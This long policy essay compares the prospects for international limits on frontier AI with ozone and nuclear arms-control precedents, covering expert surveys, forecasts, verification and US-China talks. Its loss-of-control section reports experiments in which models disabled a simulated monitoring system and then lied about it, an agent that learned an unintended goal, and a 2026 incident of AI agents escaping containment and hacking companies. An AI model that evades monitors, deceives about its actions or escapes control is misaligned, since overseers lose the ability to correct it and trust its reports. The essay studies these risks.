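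When governments signed the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987, scientists still disagreed about whether chlorine, changing winds, or the solar cycle had caused the ozone hole. Research aircraft flying into the hole that month found the most chlorine monoxide, a by-product of the ozone-destroying reaction, where ozone was lowest, but the team announced this two weeks after the signing. The negotiators had deliberately set the hole aside because nobody could yet explain it. They relied instead on the mechanism for ozone loss proposed in 1974, on models that predicted gradual losses, and on a joint international assessment by about 150 scientists.

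The treaty also required governments to review its rules at least every four years from 1990, using reports by expert panels. These reviews made it easier to turn a modest cut into a ban once the evidence was available, and scientific consensus did more to strengthen the treaty than to get it started.

Experts can agree that a harm is possible and still disagree about how soon it will come or how to prevent it. The table therefore rates these questions separately, and its entries are judgments.

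| Question | Ozone, September 1987 | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is serious harm possible? | Mostly agreed | Agreed for misuse such as cyberattacks, disputed for loss of control |
| How likely is it, and how soon? | Uncertain | Disputed, with answers from next year to never |
| What would help? | Agreed: release less of the chemicals | Disputed: a pause, better safeguards or a more resilient society |

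AI does worst on the last question, whether people agree on the solution. In 1987, it was clear that if CFCs were damaging the ozone layer, the solution was to produce less of them.

### Whether AI could cause serious harm

The International AI Safety Report is the closest equivalent to the ozone assessments. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote its second edition with guidance from more than 100 experts, including a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations. Unlike the ozone assessments, the report serves no treaty that obliges governments to act on its findings, and it makes no policy recommendations.

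They report good evidence for some dangers. Criminals and groups linked to governments already use AI in cyberattacks. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

Experts disagree about the risk of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Some think outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible. Others think that AI will never develop the abilities needed to escape control, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behavior in time.

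Researchers have proposed a mechanism for loss of control but have tested it only in pieces. An AI system would need the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that let it do so. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, so it had learned a different goal from the one they intended. In other experiments, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what they had done.

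These experiments make the mechanism credible, but they are much weaker evidence than the flights over Antarctica, where scientists observed the cause and the damage together. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, but that conclusion is already dated. Their evidence stops before December 2025, so it leaves out the 2026 incident in which AI agents escaped containment and broke into the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face.

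### What surveys of experts found

The best-known survey of AI researchers dates from 2023. Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues got answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15% of those they invited. The other two surveys in the table are more recent but chose their participants differently.

| Survey | Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
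| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 1,321 of the 2,778 researchers | Chance that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Delphi study, late 2025 | 272 invited AI experts | Chance of a catastrophe from each of 24 AI risks within five years | At least 10% for 18 of the 24 |
| Harvard event | People who came to a public talk on AI risk | Much the same as in 2023, but for AI development that continues "unimpeded" | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |

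The 2023 mean is three times the median because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. The median rose to 10% when Grace and her colleagues asked other respondents about the same outcome resulting specifically from "human inability to control" AI. Extinction through loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general, so the researchers evidently had no settled number in mind. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the source of the Harvard figures, attributes the audience's much higher estimates partly to who chose to attend.

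*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the newest of these expert surveys. It used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise. The experts put the chance of catastrophe highest, at 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or hacking, and at 16.6% for competition between developers or states.

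These figures refer to a much milder outcome than the 5% from 2023, though they sound far more alarming. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. A single bad hurricane can cause a loss that large. An expert could expect several such events and still consider human extinction very unlikely. The researchers describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

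Superforecasters, who have good records of predicting world affairs, have been less worried than AI experts. In a 2022 tournament, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 0.4%, against about 3% for AI experts. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. This weakens one reason for trusting the low estimates, although someone can misjudge the speed of AI progress and still be right that people will keep control of AI.

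### The November dispute about timing

On November 10, 2026, two groups of researchers published very different accounts of the next few years. One was the AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all its forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This means roughly that a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Less than three months earlier, the member who expected it soonest gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

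Their main evidence came from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined set of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. METR guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current extra speed. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, AI's help alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, the figure Lifland and colleagues use.

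The estimate is less certain than its precision suggests. METR's results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old speed, depending on how hard it assumed the tests were. Applying the same arithmetic to that range gives an AI contribution of between 1.1 and 2.5. METR also concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the evidence for this.

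The forecasters' methods give similar dates, from February 2027 to mid-2028, but several of them extend recent trends from the same company, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. The group's view also changed a lot within a year. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found measurable progress running at about 65% of the pace in the group's scenario. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) barely changed the forecasts. By November, the group thought that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. Even its most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large contribution by then below 4%.

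Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) gave the other account in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They too expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed at which people and organizations change will limit AI's effects on society, as two of them argued in the 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators found safe ways to shorten them.

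They also doubt that success on tests shows how close AI is to automating research. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended work. In their first trials of open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the AI agents' papers. These rejections are compatible with AI's recent breakthroughs in mathematics, since a computer can check a proof.

The two accounts are partly compatible, since a company could automate its research in 2027 while hospitals and courts took decades to adapt. They disagree about how quickly AI research itself can be automated. Most of the tests behind METR's estimate have clear goals and checkable results, and Kapoor and colleagues would expect progress to look fastest on such tests. Their case for a slower path to automated research would be much weaker if papers written by AI agents began to pass expert review.

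However, slow adoption is only limited reassurance about safety. A hospital has to retrain its staff before it benefits from a new model, but a hacker can use one on the day it is released. A model could also escape its developer's control before anyone adopts it.

Many people hold views in between. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that there are many skeptics. Mowshowitz advises rejecting any plan that needs more time than this, and any plan that fails if the crucial events come later.

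### Disagreement about the remedy

The forecasters want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, and that China could probably steal the method for training one. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They call resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defense and would put more effort into it.

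This dispute would continue even if everyone agreed on the date. A pause makes sense if the main danger is a new model that nobody can control. Resilience is more useful if the danger comes from many people misusing existing models, though hospitals that can recover quickly from a cyberattack are worth having in either case.

Experts in the Delphi study thought that practical safeguards would reduce the harm, but still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, unemployment and inequality, and environmental damage. They agreed more about who should act, naming developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies.

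Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". They may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for proof. The ozone negotiators faced the same choice and agreed to a cut they could revise. But they had 13 years between the first warning and the treaty, and could be confident that any cut in CFCs would help at least a little. A badly chosen limit on AI might do nothing, or might hold back careful developers while others continued.

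### Whether governments need scientists to agree

Governments have often acted without a scientific consensus, and have failed to act even when there was one. American consumers and regulators turned against CFC spray cans in the 1970s, long before anyone found the ozone hole. After 1945 nobody doubted what an atomic bomb could do, but proposals for international control still failed. Hatz cites work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both gained from keeping the bomb from spreading. They doubt that a broad agreement on AI is likely until the major powers have a similar understanding of what would make AI rivalry stable.

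A visible disaster can persuade people faster than a report, but only if they can tell what caused it. The Antarctic flights established the cause of ozone loss within weeks. Nine months after the strike on the school in Minab, Palantir and American officials quoted in the press still disagreed about whether AI was to blame. An AI disaster with several possible causes might strengthen what each side already believed.

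The American public is already worried. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults conducted from September 24 to 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. The poll found that 64% think AI is developing too quickly (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans), while 8% think it is developing too slowly. About eight in ten want the government to make human control of AI a high priority. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly fewer than half say the same about competing with China.

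That ranking is awkward for Donald Trump, who has resisted a slowdown because he fears it would give China an advantage. But the poll measured concern about speed, not what people would give up to slow AI down. Voters also have no obvious party to turn to, since 23% trust Democrats more on AI, 21% trust Republicans more, and 39% trust neither.

Leaders' own fears may matter more than polls. In 1983 Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, had left him "greatly depressed". He signed the INF Treaty four years later, though the film was only one influence on him. He had known the scientific facts for decades. Similarly, a leader who has already heard the warnings about AI from employees and executives might be moved by something other than another report.

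### American and Chinese statements of the danger

The United States and China have both accepted in official documents that AI could do serious harm. In November 2023 they joined other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which recognized a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan warns mainly of misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A 2024 Chinese framework for AI safety goes further on loss of control, raising the possibility that AI could one day try to seize control from humans.

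Neither government has concluded that it should slow down. The Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the September warnings as fearmongering, which is hard to reconcile with the 2024 framework unless Beijing thinks the danger is real but distant or suspects American companies' motives. The two governments also take part unequally in joint scientific work. Bengio and colleagues list China, but not the United States, among the countries that nominated members of their advisory panel.

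## Conditions that policy could create

Governments can change some of these conditions, though they can't order scientists to agree about AI. Several conditions that helped past agreements were missing when negotiators first needed them, and governments spent years putting them in place.

### What earlier governments built

In 1958 scientists from East and West met in Geneva and concluded that a network of monitoring posts could detect violations of a nuclear test ban. New American data soon showed that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. In response, ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started Project Vela in 1959, which funded detection research and about 120 standardized seismic stations in some 60 countries.

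The research came too late for the 1963 treaty, which left underground tests legal. A 1974 treaty capped them at 150 kilotons, but the United States put off ratifying it and accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the cap. This was partly because the rock under Nevada absorbs more of an explosion's shock than the rock under the main Soviet site, so Soviet tests looked larger than they were. In August and September 1988, 29 years after Vela began, each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. The 1974 treaty took effect in 1990 with new inspection rules. In 1996 governments agreed to ban all tests, but the ban is not in force because several countries, including the United States, have not ratified it.

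Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention brought in the chemical industry before they finished the text. From 1988, more than a dozen countries rehearsed inspections at their own chemical plants to find out what inspectors needed to see and which secrets they might learn. British officials rehearsed at sensitive military sites and developed "managed access", which lets the host cover equipment and log off computers while inspectors choose rooms at random. At a conference in Canberra in September 1989, industry representatives told governments that they would support a ban. The 1993 convention includes managed access, and American chemical companies lobbied the Senate to approve it in 1997. By then they also feared losing exports, because members had to restrict trade in some chemicals with countries that did not join.

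The Montreal Protocol had already used that threat. From 1990 its members could not import CFCs from countries outside the treaty, so a producer that stayed out lost many of its foreign customers. Poorer countries still had little reason to pay to fix a problem that richer ones had caused. In 1990 the members set up a fund to cover the cost of switching away from CFCs, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

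Such efforts can also fail. Governments negotiated over inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention from 1995 to 2001, and then the United States rejected the draft.

### The six conditions from easiest to hardest to change

The order and the times below are judgments, and they assume that governments start serious work now.

| Condition | How far policy could change it for AI | How soon | Who could do it |
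|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | A great deal for data centers, little for weapons software | A few years | Governments, chip designers and AI companies |
| Industry interest | A great deal within one country | One to three years | Legislatures, courts and large customers |
| Actor concentration | Moderately, mostly by keeping the number of developers small | At once, but perhaps only until the early 2030s | Countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines |
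| Scientific consensus | Moderately, by making companies share evidence | Years, or weeks after a disaster with a clear cause | Companies, independent evaluators and regulators |
| Substitutes | Somewhat, by drawing limits narrowly so that people lose less | Depends on verification | Treaty drafters and AI companies |
| Military value | Very little, though beliefs about it can change | No timetable | Rival leaders and their armed forces |

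Actor concentration falls between the conditions policy could create and those it couldn't, because governments can preserve it for a time but can't do much to bring it about. Export controls slow the developers behind the leaders, but cheaper training methods keep allowing new ones to enter.

Governments can't easily bring about scientific consensus by a set date, but they can make more evidence public. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, noted in August 2026 that Anthropic's own tests suggested AI progress had sped up, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent change in pace. Outsiders can't resolve a disagreement like that without the company's data. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the federal government's new Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting in October, commissioned a report on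 AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of the models, and assigned an official to set up incident reporting.

### Paying for verification tools

Verifiability ranks first because much of the missing work is engineering, which money can speed up. Amodo dates the verification field to a paper published in 2020, a month before GPT-3 came out. Six years later, barely 50 people worldwide work on it, by a count the Institute for Progress calls optimistic.

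Hardware is a large part of the cost. An advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and a good test cluster perhaps tens of millions. The institute wants government, companies and charities to form a consortium that would share such equipment, award prizes and build one fully verifiable data center. It also wants the Pentagon and the National Science Foundation to fund research, with Vela as the model.

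One of its proposals closely resembles the chemical industry's rehearsals. Teams would run real AI work on small clusters and sign mock agreements with one another. They could then win prizes for cheating without getting caught, or for proving that another team had cheated. This would expose weak tools before anyone relied on them, and the US government could start without China's consent.

None of this has funding yet. The institute also asks Congress for at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the government's main AI testing office, which would have many other duties. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent an average of more than $84 million a day on computing and infrastructure.

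A few verification projects are running. Lawfare describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which they jointly inspected code and then ran it on private data from several organizations. But larger sums go to other kinds of safety research. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announces more than £27 million for the Alignment Project. Progress on alignment would help, but it would not let one government check what another's data centers were doing. tomsmilton's blog post *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* urges Britain to fund verification next, partly for the diplomatic influence it would bring.

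### Registers and joint exercises

No international register of chips exists. Governments could use existing sales records to start one, and the longer they wait, the more untracked chips there will be. The American export rule of November 2026 partially substitutes for a register by making some sellers find out who will use their chips. Since 2024, the European Union has required data centers above 500 kilowatts to report their energy use to a common database. Inspectors could use this database to find large sites, but it doesn't list their chips.

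The United States and China have not yet held anything like the 1988 measurements for AI, though their researchers are closer to doing so than their governments. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, suggest that rivals could work together on verification methods and shared protocols, since this work need not reveal how to build more capable models. On November 24, 2026, Chinese and Western researchers published a paper on how the two countries might verify commitments. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, discuss research on tools that both sides could trust, and say that practical arrangements still need testing. Panda and McKeon propose an exchange among verification experts.

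Beijing announced the official channel as a formal result of the May 2026 summit, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that Washington had issued no matching statement. The September agreement on a dialogue put both governments on record. A joint test on a small cluster would be a reasonable early project and would show more about each side's intentions than another statement of principles.

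### Changing what pays for companies

A legislature can change companies' incentives faster than engineers can invent a new instrument. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026), a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, writes that Illinois has the country's first law requiring annual independent safety audits of frontier AI companies. She also argues that California's law on frontier AI has not cost America its lead in AI. That is true so far, but the law has been in force only since January, which is a short trial.

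Auditors need independence as well as access. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that California passed a law to certify independent verifiers by 2028. That might help, given that OpenAI paid for the $400,000 worth of AI services that the evaluator METR used in its recent investigation of the Hugging Face hack.

Liability applies even to companies that audits miss, and it makes them pay for harm that others would otherwise bear. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors. In Congress, Trahan plans a bill to clarify that companies can be responsible when their AI systems act harmfully, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). But a court can't collect more than a company has. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.3 trillion when it went public in November, and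 even that would not cover the damage from a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

Governments could also buy AI only from companies that accept audits. This would need no new regulator, though a military that urgently wanted the newest model might waive the rule.

Strict domestic rules could make American companies more interested in a treaty, because without one their foreign rivals would escape the cost of similar rules. DuPont once had the same reason to want a treaty. AI companies' political resistance to regulation is already weaker. The campaign group Leading the Future began with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation, some of it from OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Brockman has since called for limits on superintelligence, and Hashim and Irwin report that the group received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026.

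### Reducing what people would lose

How much people lose under a limit depends on what it forbids. The Institute for Progress proposes thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research. A company that crossed one would get incentives to move chips and staff into serving customers, developing applications or making AI safer. People would keep today's models and might get more use out of them.

A rule like this is hard to enforce between rivals, because inspectors would have to distinguish chips used for research from chips used to serve customers. Without better verification tools, the institute warns, pacing AI "could become a euphemism for pausing it", because governments would have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut down data centers. Better verification therefore improves two conditions at once, which is the best reason to fund it first.

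Leading countries could also borrow a method from the ozone fund by offering countries far from the frontier cheap access to AI models if they accept limits. No such AI fund exists, and it would have weaknesses that the ozone fund did not. A country that received money for a new refrigerator factory kept the factory, but the supplier of an AI model can cut off access at any time. Cutting off access would be a useful penalty for cheating, but the possibility also makes a promise of long-term access hard to trust. Free Chinese models already provide many of the same benefits, so countries would accept fewer limits in exchange for access to American ones.

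### The conditions that resist policy

This effort might go into the wrong conditions. AI rates worst on military value and lost benefits, which are also near the bottom of the ranking. Governments could spend ten years perfecting inspections for a treaty and still find that neither the United States nor China wants to sign it.

The best reply is that governments act on what they believe a weapon is worth, and those beliefs can change while the technology stays the same. Before the First World War nobody knew how useful gas would be, and Germany first used it in the hope of breaking the stalemate. In the earlier bargaining example, two optimistic rivals could not make a deal because their estimated chances of winning added up to 1.3, above the limit of 1.2. If either had lowered its estimate by 0.1, they could have agreed. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that rivals can bargain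 over AI while still valuing it.

Lamberth and Scharre expect military opinion of AI to become more realistic as armed forces gain experience with it, which could lower inflated hopes. But experience also creates dependence, which makes limits harder to accept. Governments' beliefs about their rivals matter too. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did the same. A government that expects its rival to cheat will prepare to do the same, and verification can change that expectation directly.

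There are some signs of change in China. Tsinghua CISS, a research center in Beijing, sees the two countries beginning to converge on the importance of AI safety, and cites Demis Hassabis and Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek. But both men have led laboratories, and their views are weak evidence of what generals think. Beliefs can also change for the worse, as Washington's did on missile defense, and a string of record-setting models could persuade American leaders that the AI race is worth winning.

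The objection is right that policy can't create a willingness to give up military advantage. Preparation still matters, because that willingness may arise suddenly and not last. When Reagan and Gorbachev wanted agreements in the late 1980s, they could draw on nearly three decades of seismic research. If leaders became alarmed about AI next year, they would have a few prototypes and about 50 specialists.

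### The Congress elected in November 2026

The new Congress will show how much American politicians are willing to do about AI. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. According to an Associated Press count cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026), at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives.

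Its most developed proposal is a stronger version of the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan first introduced with the Republican Jay Obernolte. According to Trahan, the revised bill would place independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies and require developers to report near misses. The government could order corrections or pause a model if a developer failed to control a catastrophic risk.

On Hashim's highest figures, Democrats would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes most bills require. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim expects a strong law within months and thinks a chastened Trump might sign it. AsiaOne is more doubtful because Trump has repeatedly dismissed mandatory rules, but notes that Democrats could attach AI provisions to bills Congress must pass every year.

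Voters showed more support for limits on data centers than for any particular safety rule. Trahan counts more than 40 local measures in 10 states, and voters chose restrictions in all but one. Goldman Sachs warned that temporary bans could affect about 45% of planned American data center capacity. These votes are weak evidence that voters would give up better AI, because much of the anger is about electricity bills. They could also slow American computing without a matching step from China, giving away something a negotiator might have traded.

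Congress may also be too slow. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) concede that the prospects for a federal law look grim if only a few months remain, and they put more hope in the states. A report commissioned by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommends giving the state powers to cap AI's self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to start work on the report's recommendations with the legislature in January. California could bind the leading companies based there, but it could not make a deal with the Chinese government.

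Congress could not make a treaty with China by itself either. The president negotiates treaties and the Senate must approve them by two-thirds, so even 56 Democratic senators would need Republican votes. A law on audits would mainly show whether politicians will restrain American companies. The budget for verification research would better show whether they want the option of an agreement with China. That research costs little, threatens few companies' profits and could begin before either government decides to accept limits.

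## Kinds of international agreement that the historical record favors

Governments that want to limit AI together can choose among agreements ranging from a telephone hotline to a worldwide halt. The table lists them from least to most demanding. The choice of precedents and the entries in the last column are judgments.

| Agreement | Conditions it needs | Nearest precedent | Record | Condition most likely to break it |
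|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | A shared fear of accidents | Washington-Moscow hotline, 1963 | Leaders used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 | Military value: a government may hide the failure of a secret system |
| Advance notice of large training runs | Few developers, fair verifiability | US-Soviet notice of missile launches, 1988 | Outlasted much stricter treaties | Verifiability: rivals can see a launch but not a training run |
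| Limits on narrow uses | Low military value or a good substitute | Ban on blinding lasers, 1995 | Well kept | Military value |
| Control of chip supply | Few suppliers with the same policy | Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1970s | Slowed the spread of bombs, but Pakistan and North Korea built them | Actor concentration: new suppliers appear |
| Halt to frontier development | Nearly all six | Nuclear testing moratorium, 1958–61 | Lasted almost three years, then collapsed within days | Military value |

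Agreements that leave every weapon in place have lasted well. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep announcing its missile launches under the 1988 agreement. But these agreements are also the easiest to keep, so how long they last doesn't show how much harm they prevented. A communication channel is also useless if one side won't answer, as when China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

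Agreements to give advance notice suit missile launches better than AI training runs. Satellites detect a launch almost at once, and a rival might mistake an unannounced test for an attack, so countries have their own reasons to give notice. Nobody would mistake a training run for an attack, and a rival would learn from the announcement when to expect a stronger model.

The nuclear testing moratorium is a discouraging precedent for a halt in AI development. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty or inspectors. France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb in 1960. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced it would resume testing and exploded a bomb within about two days. It carried out dozens more tests that autumn, so it must have been preparing while the moratorium still held. An informal pause in AI would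 have the same two weaknesses, because outsiders could keep going and members could prepare to leave.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China have started with the kind of agreement at the top of the table. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 reported in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* that they agreed on a formal AI dialogue that would include an emergency hotline. Bessent wanted the two countries to develop protocols for runaway AI agents and for hackers who don't work for any government.

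After the visit, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed the dialogue, with its next round due in November, and a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese announcement kept "artificial intelligence".

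The channel still lacks public rules. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on November 17 that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A hotline for nuclear crises needs few such rules because what counts as a missile attack is clear. But an AI company might discover an escaped agent and spend days deciding whether the escape was serious enough to report, first to its own government and then to a rival's.

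It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance it, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported plans to share methods for testing models. Xi and Trump discussed AI at the summit on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi as wanting closer coordination against AI's security risks. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said they had not gone into a definition of superintelligence. But Bessent's account of the trip, as AsiaOne reported it, covers only the understanding on military decisions and mentions no separate session of officials.

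Trump has been open about not wanting more than an alert system. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when he agreed to the system in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, quotes him as intending to leave regulation "exactly where it is," with the Justice Department as the main guardrail. The private talks may be consistent with the public refusals, although Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, saw a contradiction. An alert line does not reduce the American lead the way a shared limit would. Bessent drew much the same distinction in November, when he called the American lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

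### The end of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. Its terms set a duration of ten years and permitted one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021, so the treaty expired in February 2026 even though neither had withdrawn.

The recent nuclear talks resemble the AI talks. Trump and Xi met Vladimir Putin on the same day that they discussed AI in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that the three leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date and accepted no limits. Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains that China has little reason to accept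 equal limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. Trump conceded afterward that a limit would be hard to achieve, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says after talks with Xi and Putin* (2026).

New START had only two parties, clear counting rules and inspection methods that both sides had tested for decades, and they still let it lapse. It rated about as well on verifiability and actor concentration as any AI agreement realistically could, so its lapse is a reason to doubt that better verification will produce a treaty on AI.

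### A draft treaty for a halt

The most detailed plan for a halt, a 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, sorts new training runs by the total number of operations they use. The last column of this table applies the speed assumed earlier for an H100 chip, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, to the largest group of chips the draft would leave unmonitored.

| Operations in the training run | Rule | Time needed by 16 H100s |
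|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed | Less than 18 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | 18 days to 5 years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited | More than 5 years |

Someone with 16 chips could therefore evade the approval rule in under three weeks, but could hardly break the ban. According to Belfield, GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times the ceiling. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious number because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They would let the parties change that number.

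The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council, which other powerful states could join later. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips. Owners would have to move large groups of chips into monitored facilities, to which inspectors would at first need continuous physical access.

Enforcement would begin with sanctions, visa bans and export controls on chips. If these failed, the coalition would disrupt a dangerous project by other means. The draft needs these powers because its designers expect a deal covering only the United States and China to last perhaps a couple of years before another country reaches the frontier.

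These penalties would work much better on a small country than on the two that matter most. Each of the two could hurt the other's economy, but neither could safely attack the other's data centers, and a council they jointly run is unlikely to order an attack. The draft addresses this by letting both governments verify compliance themselves instead of relying on the council. That would expose cheating by either government but not punish it.

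Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that governments might abuse their new control over computing. They propose building up to the full treaty in stages.

### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield's September 2024 plan would let frontier development continue under supervision. It has four parts, each copied from another industry or from nuclear governance.

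Domestic regulation comes first. Companies would initially notify their government before a frontier training run. Later, they would also have to show before each run that it was acceptably safe, as the builder of a nuclear plant does. Operators of large data centers would file usage reports. To check these reports, an auditor could send a cryptographic puzzle to a randomly chosen chip. A chip that did not reply in time might be busy with an undeclared run. The check would not reveal what the chip was working on. Regulators could eventually block the release of models that failed independent tests.

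An International AI Agency would then harmonize and monitor these national systems. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency, it would both promote and police its technology. It would grow out of the government AI safety institutes, starting with joint model tests and reaching trial inspections of data centers only in its fifth phase. The third institution, the Secure Chips Agreement, would deny advanced chips to countries without certified rules. The United States and its allies would also build frontier models in a single public-private project.

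The sequence is sensible because each step gives governments a skill they need for the next. But small steps are easy to reverse. Belfield wrote that the first steps had already been taken, and one of them was an American executive order that required companies to report their largest training runs. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

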